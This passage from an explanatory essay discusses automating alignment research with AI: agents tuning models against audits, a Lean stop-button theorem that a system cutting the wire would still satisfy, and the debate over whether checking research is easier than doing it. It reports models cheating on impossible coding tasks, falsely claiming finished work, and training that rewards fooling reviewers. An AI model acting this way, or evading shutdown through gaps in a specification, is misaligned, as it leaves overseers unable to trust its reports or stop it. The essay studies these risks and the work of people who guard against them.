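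Chen and colleagues also asked Claude Sonnet 5 to improve an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. In about 60 hours, Sonnet closed 65% of the gap between the early version's score and a perfect score on an automated audit, in which one AI tries to provoke bad behaviour in another. The released Opus 4.8, after Anthropic's full alignment training, closed 72%. This is close to the original plan, in which each generation of AI helps to align the next. But Sonnet had been working to raise the model's score on this same audit, which covered only the ten behaviours, and nobody tested whether the improvement would survive extensive further training.

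In both experiments, people had first decided what to measure, and an agent cannot reduce a bad behaviour that nobody has thought to measure. Wen and colleagues conclude that the main bottleneck is shifting from coming up with ideas and testing them to designing good tests.

### A correct proof of the wrong property

Theorems seem to avoid these problems, because nobody can get a false one past a sound proof checker by trying repeatedly. But someone still has to make sure the formal statement means what people intended. This is called the specification problem. The following Lean code, written for illustration, describes an AI system with a stop button.

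```
structure World where
  pressed : Bool    -- someone has pressed the stop button
  wired   : Bool    -- the button is still connected

def signal (w : World) : Bool := w.pressed && w.wired
def halts  (w : World) : Bool := signal w

theorem safe_shutdown (w : World) (h : signal w = true) :
    halts w = true := h
```

The first part describes a world in which the stop signal arrives if someone has pressed the button and the button is still connected, and the system halts if the signal arrives. The theorem, `safe_shutdown`, is that the system halts whenever it receives the signal. The proof is correct, and Lean accepts it. The table shows what the proof leaves out.

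| Button pressed? | Button connected? | Does the system halt? | Does the theorem cover this case? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Yes | No | No | No |
| No | Yes or no | No | No |

People want the system to halt whenever someone presses the button, but in the second row it keeps running. A system that cut the wire would still satisfy `safe_shutdown`.

The theorem is easy to repair by starting it from `w.pressed = true`. Lean would then reject any attempted proof, because the second row is a counterexample. The failure would reveal the flaw in the design, which is a benefit of formal methods. But the repair works only because the person who wrote `World` had thought of the wire. The code doesn't represent a second copy of the system on another computer, or a system that talks people out of pressing the button, and Lean gives no warning about such omissions.

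A reassuring name makes the mistake harder to notice. In *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* (2023), the alignment researcher John Wentworth imagines someone who finds a variable called "will_kill_humans" in an AI program, sees that it is set to 99% false, and concludes that the program will not kill anyone.

In mathematics, people can usually check a formal statement against one agreed on for decades, and mismatches still occur, as in OpenAI's October release. There is no comparable agreement on a formal definition of "honest" or "safe". If developers rewarded an AI for proving safety theorems, it would have a reason to prefer statements that are easy to prove, which may be the ones that leave out the wire.

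In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds argues that explicitly written software will not outperform machine learning at what machine learning does best, so verified software will leave some risks in place. He considers verification important but warns against overstating what it can do.

### Whether checking is easier than producing

If alignment research were much easier to check than to do, people could hand over most of the work to AI and keep control of the result. In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, Leike (2022) argues that it probably is, because checking is easier in many other fields. For example, anyone can see who is winning a football match, and comparing smartphones is much easier than building one. He adds that if nobody could recognise good alignment research, human researchers would be in trouble too, since whoever solved the problem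 could not convince anyone else.

Leike's closest comparison is with scientific papers. By his estimate, a paper for NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, takes at least 1,000 hours to write and about 12 hours to review. Yet in an experiment, review committees agreed 77% of the time on whether to accept a paper. Much of that agreement could be chance, since two committees that each accepted a quarter of the papers at random would agree 62.5% of the time (0.25² + 0.75²). At that acceptance rate, committees that agreed 77% of the time would each reject nearly half of the papers the other accepted. Reviewers who agree may also share a mistaken belief. Leike grants that evaluating research is notoriously difficult, and claims only that reviewers provide a useful signal.

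He also gives exceptions. It is easier to write your own signature than to tell whether a squiggle is yours. If a reviewer can't run code because it might be malicious, rewriting it could be easier than finding a hidden flaw. In general, work designed to deceive is much harder to check.

Another exception comes from computer science, where anyone can write a program that stops, but Turing showed that no procedure can tell whether an arbitrary program will. People can get round this by accepting only programs that obviously stop. They could likewise accept only the alignment research they can follow, but they might then have to reject the best methods. Bowkis and colleagues think that aligning superintelligence may depend on arguments that people cannot follow. Mathematicians could accept an unreadable proof of the Riemann hypothesis if Lean had checked it, but no similar tool can check an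 unreadable argument that a model is safe.

Wentworth thinks the main obstacle to automating alignment research is that the people handing it to an AI would not know enough to ask for something possible or to recognise a good answer. He compares them to a client in a comedy sketch who asks an expert for seven red lines, all perpendicular to each other, some of them in green ink. Making the AI more expert would not help, he argues, and these people could not improve by trial and error because they would not notice that anything had gone wrong. He recommends that people learn more about the difficult parts of alignment themselves, and he expects even partial understanding to help.

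A reviewer of Wentworth's essay replied that understanding an idea is easier than inventing it, so cautious people who moved one step at a time might still gain something. The disagreement probably depends mainly on whether this is true. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), Wentworth guesses that Paul Christiano, who made the bet on olympiad gold, thinks solutions are generally easy to verify. Wentworth writes that if he believed this too, his views about AI would mostly match Christiano's.

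Whether checking a solution is much easier than finding one depends on the task, so both sides have good examples. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, Jason Wei lists some tasks with a large difference, such as Sudoku, which takes a long time to solve and moments to check. He thinks such tasks matter more now that reinforcement learning works well. The dispute is over whether alignment research is enough like Sudoku in this respect, and examples such as smartphones do little to settle it.

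Training makes checking harder in one respect. A commenter on *A minimal viable product for alignment*, a forum post about Leike's plan, objected that rewarding research for looking promising to reviewers also rewards whatever fools them. Bowkis and colleagues make the same argument in more detail. Training removes the errors that reviewers catch, so the remaining errors are mostly ones they miss. An AI may also make mistakes that no person would think to look for, such as naming a file `scheming_test.py` and so revealing the test's purpose to the model being tested.

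Current models sometimes misreport their work. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' tests in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished a task in 29% of samples. People can easily catch many of these errors today, but more capable models will do work that is harder to check.

Carlsmith takes a position between Leike and Wentworth. People judge a colleague's research partly by what they know about her, such as whether she is honestly trying to get it right, and they know less of this kind about an AI. He therefore wants researchers to study how AI systems produce their work as well as the work itself. He also stresses that the first automated researchers only need to match the best people, so their work should be much easier to check than a superintelligence's. These systems could start with experiments, including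 some on how to check conceptual research, and use the results to automate the rest of alignment research.

The April experiment supports both Leike's argument and Wentworth's. Wen and colleagues spent far less time understanding and verifying the agents' methods than they would have spent inventing them, as Leike's argument implies. But they foresaw none of the tricks, as Wentworth's suggests. They caught several afterwards, but their problem had correct answers to compare with, while a judgement about a future model has none until the model is in use.

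### Whether capabilities research comes first

Bowkis and colleagues give the main reason to expect capabilities research to be easier to automate than alignment research. Developers can usually measure the ability they are trying to improve, so they train a model, test it, change the training and repeat. Alignment researchers care about how a model will behave when it has the chance to do serious harm, which they cannot measure directly.

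Mistakes also have different consequences in capabilities and alignment research. Physicists believed for much of the 19th century that light travelled through an invisible medium, the ether, until experiments and a better theory changed their minds. Capabilities researchers usually discover their errors in the same way, when a model does worse than expected. If researchers wrongly believe that a model is safe, they might find out only after its release, when it may be too late to try again.

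Alignment experiments may also get slower. In the August experiment, training took about 30 minutes, so up to 96 training runs could fit in 48 hours. If a behaviour appears only after a model has worked on something for two days, only one run fits in that time. Chen and colleagues therefore expect alignment to keep improving, but perhaps more slowly than capabilities.

The gap may also be small, because the two fields share much of their work, such as writing code and running experiments, and the same agents can do it for both. Carlsmith also notes that companies have a strong commercial reason to solve cheating and flattery by AI, since these problems would hold back capabilities research too. He does not find this fully reassuring, because the solutions could come too late, when AI is already improving very fast.

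Leike reported in January that his team had made little progress on hard fuzzy tasks, despite working on them for much of 2025. But he also said that decisions requiring research taste took only a very small fraction of their time. If that fraction were 5%, Amdahl's law would allow a speed-up of up to 20 times without automating any of those decisions. The formula only covers how long the work takes, though, not whether it is right. A reader of his post objected that these small decisions occur throughout the work, including in how an agent structures its code and which patterns it mentions. Copies of the same model would tend to make the same mistakes, and there might be no independent group to correct them.

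Alignment research can fall behind if AI speeds it up less than capabilities research. Suppose that before AI sped up either field, a company released a new model every year and aligning each one took a year of research. If AI makes capabilities research *c* times faster and alignment research *a* times faster, the company finishes *a*/*c* of the alignment work before the next model arrives, or all of it if *a* is at least as large as *c*.

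| Speed-up of capabilities research | Speed-up of alignment research | Alignment work finished in time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 100% |
| 2 | 1.5 | 75% |
| 4 | 2 | 50% |
| 10 | 3 | 30% |

In every row, alignment research speeds up but falls further behind capabilities research. The real situation could be worse, because more capable models have more ways to misbehave and may take more work to align. It could be better if companies moved staff and computing power from capabilities to alignment. METR estimates that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before, but this does not show which row applies, because it does not measure how much alignment research has sped up.

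A company could also close the gap by holding back each new model until the alignment work was done. The second column would then determine the pace. Carlsmith considers such restraint extremely important even if AI successfully automates alignment research. But he doubts that companies and governments will manage very much of it, which is one of his main reasons for wanting to automate alignment research.
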